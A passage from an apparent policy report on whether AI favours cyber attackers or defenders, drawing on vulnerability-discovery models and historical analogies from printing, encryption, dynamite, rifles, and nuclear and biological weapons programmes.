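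The defender may have to search very thoroughly to reach the safe end of the curve. In a system with 1,000 flaws, the attacker can expect 9.9 zero days if each side finds 10 flaws, 250 if each finds 500, and 9.9 again if each finds 990. The defender is therefore no safer when both sides know 99% of the flaws than when both know 1%. To bring the expected number below one, the defender would have to find 999 of the 1,000.

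Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear, and that finding a flaw is enough to stop it becoming a zero day. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. Partly for this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe say that the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding is ambiguous.

They also give four conditions that together produce the pattern:

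- Full defence of any one weak point makes an attack there fail.
- With enough spending, the defender can fully protect every weak point.
- At lower levels of spending, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at one or more of those points.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors fired in large enough numbers to fill the sky around a ship would get in each other's way. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping a missile, and every missile that gets through hits the ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors would produce two hits on average, and 100 against 100 would produce 20. More spending on both sides therefore helps the attacker. Drone swarms are a less certain case, because defending drones can hover and coordinate, and might be able to fill the space around a target.

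Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for future work. The second condition looks hard to meet for such attacks, because a society would need protection against every pathogen someone might release.

### When publishing knowledge helps attackers more

Anyone who publishes a discovery gives it to attackers and defenders alike. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) analyses which side gains more. Publication mainly helps attackers who have the skill to use a discovery but would not have made it themselves. AI could enlarge this group by helping less skilled people apply what they read, but it could also shrink the group by helping people make more discoveries themselves.

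Whether defenders gain from the knowledge depends on whether a fix is possible and how quickly it reaches everyone who needs it. Programmers can usually fix a software flaw with a patch, a small change that removes the flaw, and the developer can quickly send it to millions of machines over the internet. Publishing a software flaw therefore often helps defenders, especially if the developer gets a warning first.

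Biological weaknesses are harder to fix than software flaws, and the fixes are harder to distribute. Nobody can rewrite the human immune system to remove a weakness, and a vaccine may take a long time to develop, if one is possible. Health workers then have to get it to people all over the world. Hardware can also be slow to fix, because owners may have to replace the device. Social systems are even harder to fix than hardware. For example, if criminals can imitate a relative's voice, a software update won't stop people from trusting voices they know. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that AI researchers should not borrow the rules of computer security without checking that their own discoveries are as easy to defend against as software flaws.

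The contrast between software and biology is not absolute, because some biological defences work without anyone knowing which pathogen is coming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several, including measures that reduce the spread of disease indoors and drugs that work against many viruses. If governments put these in place in advance, a published discovery would give attackers less of an advantage.

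Software patches protect only the people who install them. A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the new version of a program with the old one to find the flaw, so anyone who has not installed the patch may be in more danger than before it came out. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a model of how AI companies should time their releases, includes this use of patches as a second route to an attack.

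### Why defenders might gain more

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and considered how AI might change each. He concluded that the subject is too varied for one overall answer. Several of his arguments are encouraging for defenders. They design their own networks, can watch what happens on them, and can give their AI systems as much computing power as they can afford, whereas an intruder has to work quietly to avoid discovery.

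Lohn thinks AI may help most with work that is easy but tedious. One standard US guide to securing information systems is almost 500 pages long, and small organisations rarely have the staff to follow such advice. AI could do much of this work for them and clean up huge amounts of old code that people have neither the time nor the interest to check. On this view, small organisations would gain most, because large ones already employ skilled teams.

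There is some evidence that AI can do the technical part. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems found and patched flaws in real open-source software without human help. By the competition's end in August 2025, one system had found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if attackers and defenders each found 77% of all flaws independently, about 18% of the flaws would be zero days, which is down from a peak of 25% but still far from safe.

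*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites a more direct comparison, in which AI agents attacked and defended in 23 contests. The defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while the attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. But the difference was no longer statistically significant once the defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion, which is closer to what a hospital or bank needs. *Certifying Ghosts* interprets this as a balance between the two sides, but the evidence is weak, since 23 contests may be too few to reveal a real difference in either direction.

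According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also takes the public position that AI can ultimately be a net benefit for security, and that defenders' success depends on adopting it at least as quickly as attackers do.

### Why attackers might gain more

The argument that AI favours attackers rests mainly on their ability to tolerate failure. Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI agents don't need to be expert hackers, because an attacker who can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost needs only a few successes. A defender's mistakes do more harm. For example, a defensive AI system that wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools but have no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, while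 attackers face no such constraint.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), by Yujin Potter and colleagues, lists defensive abilities that can also help attackers. For example, a system that writes patches can also write malicious code. Potter and colleagues limit their forecast to the short term. Happe and colleagues also expect attackers to gain in the short term, but think that AI may eventually give many more people access to good defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has the same order, with attackers gaining first and defenders later, though none of these works shows how long the attackers' advantage would last.

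Small organisations might suffer most during that period. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) contrasts leading firms willing to pay for the latest defences with organisations that are slow to update. As attacks become cheaper, criminals can afford to go after the slow ones. These are largely the organisations that Lohn expects AI to help most. Both predictions could be right, because AI can make good security affordable for a small clinic and also make it worth attacking. Which happens first depends on how soon the clinic, or the company that supplies its software, starts using the new tools.

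One invented scenario in Brundage and colleagues' report describes such a gap. AI first improves the security of large companies and some governments. A year or two later, criminals use the same methods to spread ransomware. Fully updated computers mostly resist it, but older phones, laptops and household devices do not, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each to recover their data or devices.

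Attackers can also adapt to the defences they meet. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models this as a fall in the protection defenders get for each dollar they spend on AI. Defenders can use AI to attack their own systems and look for weaknesses, but they still have to fix them without breaking anything. In the model, having more systems to protect no longer puts the defender at a disadvantage if a warning from one system fully informs the defence of all the others. The paper suggests that separate organisations would benefit similarly from sharing warnings, but does not derive this formally.

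### The assumptions that decide

Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders can ever run out of flaws to fix. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves that defenders of AI systems will eventually block every attack if the number of possible attacks is finite. The proof requires that defenders always have some chance of discovering each remaining attack, that repairs work, and that later updates do not undo them. If new attacks keep becoming possible, defenders may eventually block each one but never be safe from all of them at once.

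AI can add or remove software flaws as well as find them. It could write safer code and repair old programs, but Lohn also expects it to produce much more code, some of it too complex for people to understand easily. The optimistic end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve requires defenders to find flaws faster than programmers, human or AI, create them.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers who multiply while defenders find and patch flaws. In one version, the expected number of attacks grows without limit unless attackers multiply more slowly than defenders find flaws and more slowly than defenders patch them. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up both sides. Patching becomes fast enough but discovery does not, so the defenders lose control. Spending more on patching would not prevent this.

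Installing a patch is often the slowest stage of fixing a flaw. Lohn notes that organisations have usually taken much longer to install patches than developers have taken to write them. An update may require a restart, annoy users or cause an outage. He therefore expects AI to help more by testing updates than by writing them faster. Theories that count a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it leave out this delay, which makes defence look easier than it is.

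The balance between attack and defence also depends on access, because attackers and defenders may not have equally good AI. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) lists access and release methods among six factors that affect this balance. Open release helps both sides, while restricted release can slow misuse but also keep useful tools from defenders. A head start helps defenders most if they can finish their repairs before attackers catch up.

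Whether attack or defence has the advantage also depends on the kind of harm. A bank that stops 99% of frauds has solved most of its problem, because its losses depend on the total. Someone who wants to start a pandemic may need to succeed only once, so a defence that stops 99% of attempts could still fail if there are enough of them. Happe and colleagues note that the cost of a laboratory limits how many people can attempt a biological attack. However, society would find it much harder to repair the weakness that such an attack exploits.

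## What printing and encryption show

Printing and encryption each gave many people an ability that a small group had controlled. Authorities expected serious harm from both and tried to prevent it, and enough time has passed to compare their fears with what happened. Economists and sociologists have measured some effects of printing city by city. The evidence on encryption is more recent and comes mostly from official statistics, court cases and police operations.

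### Cheaper books

Before Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, Europeans copied most texts by hand. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, counts 205 European cities that had adopted printing by 1500 and reports that the price of books fell by two-thirds in those 50 years. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, estimates that nearly 8 million books had been printed by 1500, while *What is an Incunabulum?* estimates about 20 million volumes, followed by almost 200 million in the next century.

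The printing press let many more people own books, but few could print them. The equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in 4 to 10 years, and early printers kept the recipe for their metal type secret. A government that wanted to control printing could therefore watch a limited number of workshops instead of every reader.

The cities with presses seem to have gained a lot. Dittmar found that they had grown no faster than similar cities before 1500, but grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600. Printers might have picked promising places, so Dittmar also estimated the effect using each city's distance from Mainz, which affected how early printing arrived but had not predicted growth before Gutenberg. The estimates depend heavily on the method, with about 21% of extra growth over the century in a basic comparison and about 78% in the one based on distance. Most of the gain went to ports,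 where merchants could profit from printed manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping. The gain in cities without ports was small enough to be chance.

Print probably did less to spread industrial skills, because these mostly travelled with skilled workers. Printing itself spread this way. The first known published instructions for casting type date from 1540, some 90 years after Gutenberg's invention, and by then printers had long since carried the craft across Europe. Most of the early printers had been apprentices of Gutenberg and his partners or had learned from such apprentices. Much of what they knew was tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and which written instructions do not fully convey.

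### Protestants and witch-hunters

The upheavals that researchers have linked to printing came mainly from ideas. Martin Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Using distance from Mainz as Dittmar did, Rubin estimates that having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. The journal version, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014), treats 29 points as the minimum effect by 1600. The decline suggests that printing helped Protestantism to arrive, while politics and other forces had more to do with whether it lasted.

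The Catholic Church and Luther's followers disagreed about whether this was a harm, since the Church considered his teachings heresy and his followers believed them, but the religious wars that followed were terrible for both. German cities with early presses grew more slowly than those without between 1500 and 1800, which Dittmar links to the Thirty Years War of 1618–1648. He treats the war as connected to printing, because printing had helped to spread the religious division behind it.

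The clearest case of harm from printing is witch-hunting. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. People had believed in witches for centuries, but in 1487 the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus maleficarum*, which described witches as members of a satanic conspiracy and told judges how to investigate, interrogate and convict them. It went through 28 editions by 1650. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) tested its influence on 553 cities, about a quarter of which held at least one trial. When the number of editions from the previous ten years rose from its average of 1.1 to 2.8, the odds that a city would begin holding trials rose by 30%. A city's trade links and trials in nearby cities also raised the odds.

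The evidence that the *Malleus* caused witch trials is only suggestive. The count of recent editions in any given year was the same for every city, so the book's influence cannot be fully separated from that of other changes over the same decades. Cities closer to a place of publication were no more likely to start trials, although Doten-Snitker and colleagues point out that books travel. They also answer the objection that printers were merely serving local demand, since only five of the nine cities that printed the book held trials.

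The *Malleus* contained a procedure as well as an idea, so it is closer to a manual for causing harm than Luther's pamphlets are. But its most important readers were magistrates, who already had courts, prisons and executioners. The book gave them a new reason to use these means. Most worries about AI are about people who already have a motive to cause harm but lack the means. None of these studies measures the harm people did with printed technical instructions, so they don't show how dangerous such instructions were.

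### Licences and forbidden books

Catholic authorities responded to Protestant printing with lists of forbidden books. The University of Paris issued a formal list in 1544, and the first papal Index of Prohibited Books followed in 1559. *The unintended consequences of censorship* (Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert, 2022) compared how often printers published authors before and after a local index named them. Printing of the listed authors fell, especially in cities near the place that issued the list. Distant printers may have faced weaker enforcement, or they may not have heard about the ban.

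Enforcement also depended on politics. According to Comino, Galasso and Graziano's *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, printers in Venice faced very little censorship until 1547, when a change in the European balance of power altered the republic's relations with the Pope. The Index reduced the supply of banned books but did not end it. Outside Venice, forbidden books circulated secretly or came from presses beyond the censors' reach, as the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation* describes.

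Censorship may also have driven talent away. Becker and colleagues looked at where famous Germans were born and died, and found that cities that defied the Index attracted more of them. Those cities may have had other attractions, but we would expect this pattern if thinkers preferred places where they could publish.

England tried to control the whole printing industry. An Act of 1662 banned printing without a licence and limited the number of people in the trade. It also required smiths to notify the Stationers' Company, the guild of London printers and booksellers, before making ironwork for a press. In April 1695 the House of Commons listed 18 reasons for refusing to renew the Act. The first was that it had "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made", which was to prevent seditious and treasonable printing. Members also complained that the Act supported the Stationers' monopoly,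 allowed officials to search homes by day or night, and banned "offensive" books without defining the word. They remarked that if the Catholic James II had still been king, "offensive" would have covered books against Catholicism.

A few months before Parliament ended press licensing, the philosopher John Locke circulated a memorandum against it among his allies there. Robertson (2020), in *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered*, cites this as one reason to doubt the historian Thomas Macaulay's view that Parliament acted without considering whether a free press was good or bad. Locke argued that people should be free to print whatever they would say aloud, and should answer for it afterwards if they broke the law. A writer who wanted controls replied in 1699 that punishment comes too late, perhaps after the "Infection" has already spread. Locke's rule suits a libel, which a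 court can punish and a reply can correct, far better than a harm that nobody can undo.

New newspapers, including the *Post Boy* and the *Flying Post*, appeared within months of the Act's expiry, according to the publisher Gale. Several attempts to restore press regulation failed. England no longer required approval before publication but could still punish people for what they published. Robert Crosfeild, who campaigned against corruption, went to prison in 1696 and several times after that.

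### How encryption reached the public

For most of the twentieth century, governments did nearly all advanced work on encryption, and in the United States the National Security Agency (NSA) dominated it. Encryption was also hard for ordinary people to use because the sender and receiver first had to share a secret key. An army could send keys by courier, but two strangers had no safe way to agree on one.

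Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman removed that obstacle in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). In a public-key system, each person has two mathematically related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had discovered the main ideas a few years earlier, and the agency kept them secret until 1997. Secrecy gave the state only a short lead, because outsiders found the same mathematics on their own.

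In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that brought public-key encryption to personal computers. Copies soon spread abroad, although US export rules treated strong encryption as a munition. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging anyone. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book. The export rules covered software but not printed books, so volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

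People could have the program and still be unable to use it. Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP, and only a third succeeded. Encrypted messaging became widespread in the 2010s, when apps such as WhatsApp began encrypting messages automatically.

### Clipper, export rules and the courts

The US government feared that encryption would let criminals and terrorists evade wiretaps. This fear was mainly about P, the chance of success in the product N × P × h, because the police would hear about fewer plots in time to stop them.

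In 1993, the Clinton administration responded with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of each chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Each call began with a block of data from which investigators could recover the key for that call. The receiving chip checked this block and would not work if the check failed.

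Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a way around this in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The check was only 16 bits long, so a made-up block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A computer could try random blocks until one worked, which took about 42 minutes. The user could then communicate with the government's strong encryption, and the investigators' key would not decrypt the messages. The delay made the method awkward for live phone calls but practical for stored messages. A longer check would have made the attack far harder, so Blaze had not shown that all such schemes must fail, but he had shown that one outsider could find a flaw in a system the NSA designed. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government abandoned the plan.

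Export rules were the government's other means of control. For much of the 1990s, American companies could not easily export encryption software with keys longer than about 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key from the Netscape web browser in eight days, using spare computing time on ordinary workstations. The 128-bit keys in the American version of the browser had 2^88 times as many possible values, or about 3 followed by 26 zeros.

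Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the US government in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel held that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained publication, much as Locke had objected to licences for books. The appeals court then withdrew the decision to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court also ruled, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the US constitution protects source code as speech, but the ruling did not settle how far a government may regulate what the code does when it runs.

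The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had already recommended a change of policy in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The report concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed its disadvantages, even though some investigations would become harder. It opposed any ban on encryption within the United States and recommended looser export rules and more help for the police in developing new methods. Thirteen of the 16 committee members had clearance to see classified evidence, and they judged that the public could debate the question properly without that evidence. In January 2000 the government let companies export consumer encryption products of any strength to most countries after a technical review of the products.

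### Were criminals out of reach?

The government's fear seemed wrong at first. The Administrative Office of the US Courts, which publishes yearly wiretap statistics, began collecting data on encryption in 2001. It recorded no wiretap that encryption had defeated until 2012, when there were four. By 2019, investigators encountered encryption in several hundred of about 3,200 wiretaps and could not read the messages in most of those cases. These numbers may understate the problem, since police have little reason to request a wiretap they expect to fail.

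Other official figures overstated how often encryption blocked investigators. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) said that in 2017 it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices despite having legal authority. In 2018 the Washington Post reported that the FBI had counted many devices more than once, and that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

Organised criminals did adopt encryption, as the government had predicted, but it did not always protect them. Thousands bought encrypted phones from a company called EncroChat, which had about 60,000 users. In 2020 French and Dutch police got into the network and copied messages from the phones themselves, so they did not need to break the encryption. By mid-2023 this had led to more than 6,500 arrests, according to Europol, the European Union's police agency. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone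 service, ANOM. It distributed about 12,000 devices to criminals in more than 100 countries and read their messages. Police announced over 800 arrests in June 2021.

These operations worked partly because criminals gathered on networks made for them. Police could not easily do the same to an app that a billion innocent people use. No one can count the crimes that police never discovered because of encryption. Encryption probably made some investigations much harder, but police found more ways around it than the warnings of the 1990s suggested. Modern phones also give investigators location records and contact lists, which police in the 1990s mostly lacked.

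Encryption can be used to attack people as well as to protect their data, a danger that the debate about wiretaps largely left out. In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung described how a malicious program could use public-key encryption to lock a victim's files so that only the attacker had the key. Ransomware gangs later turned this method into a major criminal business. The government's plan for access to telephone calls would not have prevented this.

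### The cost of deliberate weakness

Many web servers still supported deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption in 2015, fifteen years after most of the rules behind it ended, because programmers had kept it for compatibility. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that this let an attacker interfere when a browser and a server agreed on how to encrypt a connection, and make them use an export-grade method based on a 512-bit number.

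Because many servers used the same number, the researchers could spend a week on calculations for one number and then break each further connection that used it in about a minute. Of the vulnerable servers, 82% shared a single number, which exposed connections to about 7% of the secure sites among the million most popular. Other researchers had announced a similar weakness two months earlier. It is unclear whether criminals or spies had already used either weakness, but the export rules had endangered the people they were supposed to protect.

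Access built for the police can also help intruders. In 2024 US officials said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into American telephone companies and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. A federal cybersecurity official then advised Americans to use encrypted messaging, although parts of the US government had spent decades trying to limit encryption.

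### Comparing them with AI

All three technologies made it cheaper to spread an ability, but they gave their users different kinds of help.

| | Printing | Encryption | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | Text | Protection for messages and files | Advice, and tasks that the system carries out |
| Cost of another copy | Much lower than before, but paper and transport were expensive | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for open weights, though running the model costs money |
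| Help when something goes wrong | None beyond the text | None | Can answer questions and suggest corrections |
| Use in an attack | Spreads propaganda and instructions | Hides the attacker or locks the victim's files | Can find flaws, write tools and run parts of an attack |

In the late 1500s, carrying books about 360 kilometres across France added 20% to their price, as Dittmar notes, while sending an open-weight model across a continent costs almost nothing. The developer of a closed model can still withdraw it, which was not possible with a printed book or a copy of PGP.

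Printed instructions left readers to work out the difficult parts alone, which helps explain why industrial skills spread when workers moved. A user can tell an AI system what went wrong and get a suggestion for another attempt, so the system may supply some of the coaching that an apprentice got from a master. The difference is greatest for work on a computer, where an AI agent can do the task itself. Most participants in the PGP experiment, for example, failed at their task even though they had the software. An AI agent could remove the difficulty for people like them by operating the program.

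The history of encryption provides a good argument against restricting AI. Strong encryption was available outside the United States in the 1990s, so American export rules did little to reduce the risk from determined criminals. The rules mainly burdened law-abiding companies and left their customers with weaker protection. The police adapted, and an expert committee with access to secret evidence still favoured wider use of encryption. If attackers can get good open-weight models anyway, restrictions on AI could likewise leave defenders with worse tools for little gain in safety.

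One argument against applying the precedent to AI is that encryption makes a criminal harder to catch but doesn't supply the means of committing the crime. An AI system that finds software flaws or troubleshoots an experiment can supply part of those means, so it might raise all three terms of N × P × h, not only P. Governments could also wait to see what encryption did, because no single hidden conversation was likely to cause a global disaster. They would have less room for error with AI that could help someone start a pandemic.

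Control may also be more practical for AI than it was for encryption, at least for a while. The essential mathematics of public-key encryption fits on a few pages, and one programmer could write PGP, while training the strongest AI models takes enormous computing power that few companies have. Export-grade encryption also put a weakness into everyone else's equipment, which a limit on who may use a model need not do.

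Both arguments are good, but they fit different abilities. The encryption precedent is most relevant to AI that secures software, since restricting such AI would leave more people exposed. It is least relevant to AI that helps with dangerous pathogens, where few people have a legitimate use for the ability and a mistake could kill millions. AI that finds software flaws falls in between, because it can be used for both attack and defense.

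### What analogies can prove

A historical case can disprove a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions. The Index of Prohibited Books reduced the printing of works by writers it named, so controls on information sometimes work. Encryption spread without the collapse of policing that officials had warned about, so an official warning of disaster does not prove that disaster will follow.

Cases like these cannot show how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, because there are too few of them and writers usually choose them knowing how they ended. There is also no way to test how many witch trials would have taken place in the sixteenth century without printing. The past is a biased sample too, because a technology that had destroyed civilisation would have left nobody to write its history. Five centuries of survival with the printing press are therefore weak evidence about the risks of AI,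 which can do very different things.

An analogy is more useful when it identifies a cause that people can look for in the new case. Export-grade encryption did damage because it deliberately weakened software that millions of people relied on. Anyone who cites it against a rule for AI should be able to name the weakness the rule would create. If the rule only delays access, GCHQ's few years of secrecy are a better comparison.

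## What explosives, rifles, nuclear and biological weapons and leaked hacking tools show

The history of weapons is more direct evidence of how violent people choose their tools than the history of printing or encryption. Dynamite, the Kalashnikov rifle and a set of stolen American hacking tools all reached people who used them to do harm. Small groups have almost never managed to make nuclear or biological weapons, although governments and experts expected both to spread.

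### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, after years of work on explosives that were powerful but dangerous to handle. Armies had little use for it because it was too violent for artillery, but railway builders and miners bought huge quantities. Governments hesitated to restrict such a useful product, and rival firms soon sold as many as 125 varieties, according to *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Audrey Kurth Cronin's book *Power to the People* (2020). Anyone in Oregon could buy dynamite for 36 cents a pound (Cronin, 2020, *Technology and Strategic Surprise*).

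Anarchists, Irish nationalists and Russian revolutionaries made dynamite into bombs that one person could carry. Cronin, who studies security and terrorism, collected 1,291 reports of bombings for her book. The vast majority took place within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives, according to Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*. This suggests that attacks happened where explosives were easier to get, although the factories also tended to be near the cities and mines where political conflict was worst. Some attackers wanted training as well as explosives. History Ireland's *The dynamiters* describes a "dynamite school" that one group of Irish nationalists ran in Brooklyn.

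Dynamite killed far fewer people than the fear of it suggested. The historian Richard Bach Jensen (2014) writes that people at the time reacted to it much as a later generation reacted to the atomic bomb, but his *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914* (2015) counts just over 220 deaths outside Russia from real or alleged anarchist attacks, or about six a year. Anarchists killed some of their most famous victims, including President Carnot of France, Empress Elisabeth of Austria and King Umberto of Italy, with blades and handguns. In Russia, where the state partly collapsed during the revolution of 1905, anarchists probably killed a thousand people or more. Dynamite was available in both places, so the breakdown of order explains more of the difference than access to explosives does.

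Several European countries passed laws against the criminal use of explosives in the 1880s, beginning with Britain in 1883. Hammes, following Cronin, credits regulation with reducing the bombings in Europe. The United States did not regulate dynamite effectively, and bombings there continued until the country dealt with the social problems behind them.

Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, puts more weight on politics and policing. Britain, which largely escaped anarchist terrorism, had stable institutions, the largest trade union movement in the world, and a police Special Branch that prevented several bombings. Spain passed an anti-anarchist law in 1894, but two years later a bomb killed people in a religious procession in Barcelona, and the authorities tortured innocent anarchists in response. Michele Angiolillo, an Italian anarchist,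 saw one torture victim's scars in London and later assassinated the Spanish prime minister. Governments also tended to pass laws after the worst attacks, when some decline was likely anyway. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that brutal repression made the violence worse, but the evidence that controls on explosives reduced it is suggestive at best.

### The Kalashnikov

The Soviet Union adopted the AK-47 rifle in the late 1940s and at first kept it secret, withholding it even from its North Korean allies during the Korean War. The outside world got a good look at it only in 1956, when a newspaper photograph showed a Hungarian rebel holding one. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then used the rifle to win allies and pay for goods, and within a few years factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making it. Yugoslavia copied it without permission. Secrecy had delayed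 the rifle's spread by less than a decade, and the secrecy ended mainly because the Soviet government found it more useful to share the rifle.

According to *Power to the People*, a review of Cronin's book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the rifle was designed for conscripts with no military training. It was light and reliable, and a new user could learn to take it apart quickly. This design let people use it with little skill.

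Cronin points out that rebels won 34.9% of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949 but 55% after 1950. She does not claim that the rifle was the only reason, and the comparison is weak evidence even for a partial effect. The later period begins before the Soviet Union exported the rifle. It also includes the Cold War, when many rebels had foreign backers, and the end of the European empires.

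Death counts are more informative, and they show that many small attacks with an ordinary weapon can do more harm than the spectacular attacks people fear most. Cronin quotes a journalist's estimate that Kalashnikovs kill 250,000 people a year, counting deaths caused by all users, including armies. Even if the true number is a tenth of that, the rifle kills more people in a week than anarchists outside Russia killed in almost four decades.

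### What violent groups look for

Cronin argues that violent groups usually adapt widespread technology rather than use the newest. They look for weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and effective in many situations. A weapon is also more useful to them if it makes a good symbol and works well with other new technologies, as dynamite did with the mass-market newspapers that reported every explosion. Private groups don't need to match an army, because what they can do with modern digital technology is, in Cronin's words, "good enough to kill and to have widespread political impact".

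She contrasts "open" technologies, which people can buy and adapt, with "closed" ones, such as radar and nuclear weapons, which are expensive and under state control. The AK-47 began as a closed technology and became an open one, so the distinction depends partly on what governments decide.

A list based on two successful weapons might only describe what those two have in common. The political scientist Deborah Avant asked in the roundtable why Cronin had chosen them. Cronin replied that she had also looked at many other firearms and at explosives that did not catch on in the same way, such as guncotton and gelignite. That makes the list more credible, but she picked dynamite and the Kalashnikov because of their outsized effects, so we can't use it to estimate how often a technology with these traits stays harmless. Avant also objected that nearly every item on the list describes a good consumer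 product. A government that restricted everything cheap, simple and portable would stop far more useful activity than violence.

Chatbots and AI agents have most of the traits on Cronin's list, but the strongest models are new and still mostly under their developers' control. Jennifer Spindel, another reviewer in the roundtable, noted that Nobel collected no information about who used his dynamite, whereas some Chinese-made drones sent their location to the manufacturer at every launch. The developer of a closed AI model can similarly monitor its use, while an open-weight model can be run without its developer knowing who is using it.

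### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The next year the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, set out to learn how much of the difficulty of building a bomb lay in designing it. In its Nth Country Experiment, it asked physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design one using only public sources. The National Security Archive (2025) published newly declassified records of the project and described how it worked.

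Three physicists took part, though not always at the same time, and they spent about three person-years on the design. They could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid all classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. By the end of 1966 they had a design that a machine shop could have built from. A weapons designer later told one of them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on roughly the scale of the Hiroshima bomb.

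The experiment was an early test of one part of a threat model on its own. It showed that secrecy about design was a weak barrier, at least against very able people. The participants were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the 1940s had not known. Nobody built the device, so the experiment did not test the practical skills needed to make one.

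Producing the nuclear material would have been a far larger job. The project's estimate was about $60 million for the plant and $10 million a year to run it, with several hundred staff.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive calls access to nuclear material the most significant barrier to their spread, and for a terrorist group it surely is. It matters less for countries such as Germany and Japan, which have the industry and the scientists to build a bomb but have chosen not to. Treaties and alliances gave them reasons to hold back. The number is low because other countries lack either the motive or the means, and governments have worked hard to limit both.

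### Biological weapons

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, argues in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, that the main barrier to making biological weapons is tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. A biologist may judge that cells "look happy" without being able to say what that means. Living organisms are also sensitive to small differences in conditions and handling, so a written method that works for one person can fail for another. She thinks the nuclear example has misled people about biology. Experts learned from it to ask who could get the material, and since the equipment for biological work has many ordinary uses and is on general sale, they concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make.

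Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) concludes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that bioweapons programmes rarely achieve the results their sponsors expect, however much they spend. Her evidence comes largely from interviews with people who worked on the American and Soviet programmes. Veterans of the American programme, which hired from the best universities, told her that it took about two decades before they felt they understood their agents well enough. The staff of a new Soviet centre opened in the 1970s included leading virologists and were trained by specialists from an existing weapons facility, but they still needed about five years. Experience with one agent was of little use with another, so a group that failed and switched to an agent that looked easier had to start again. In her view, only these two states ever succeeded, and their success was limited.

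Forecasts that ignored these difficulties have done badly. In 2008 a US commission predicted an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one, by 2013 (Adalja, 2015, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*). No large biological attack took place in that time.

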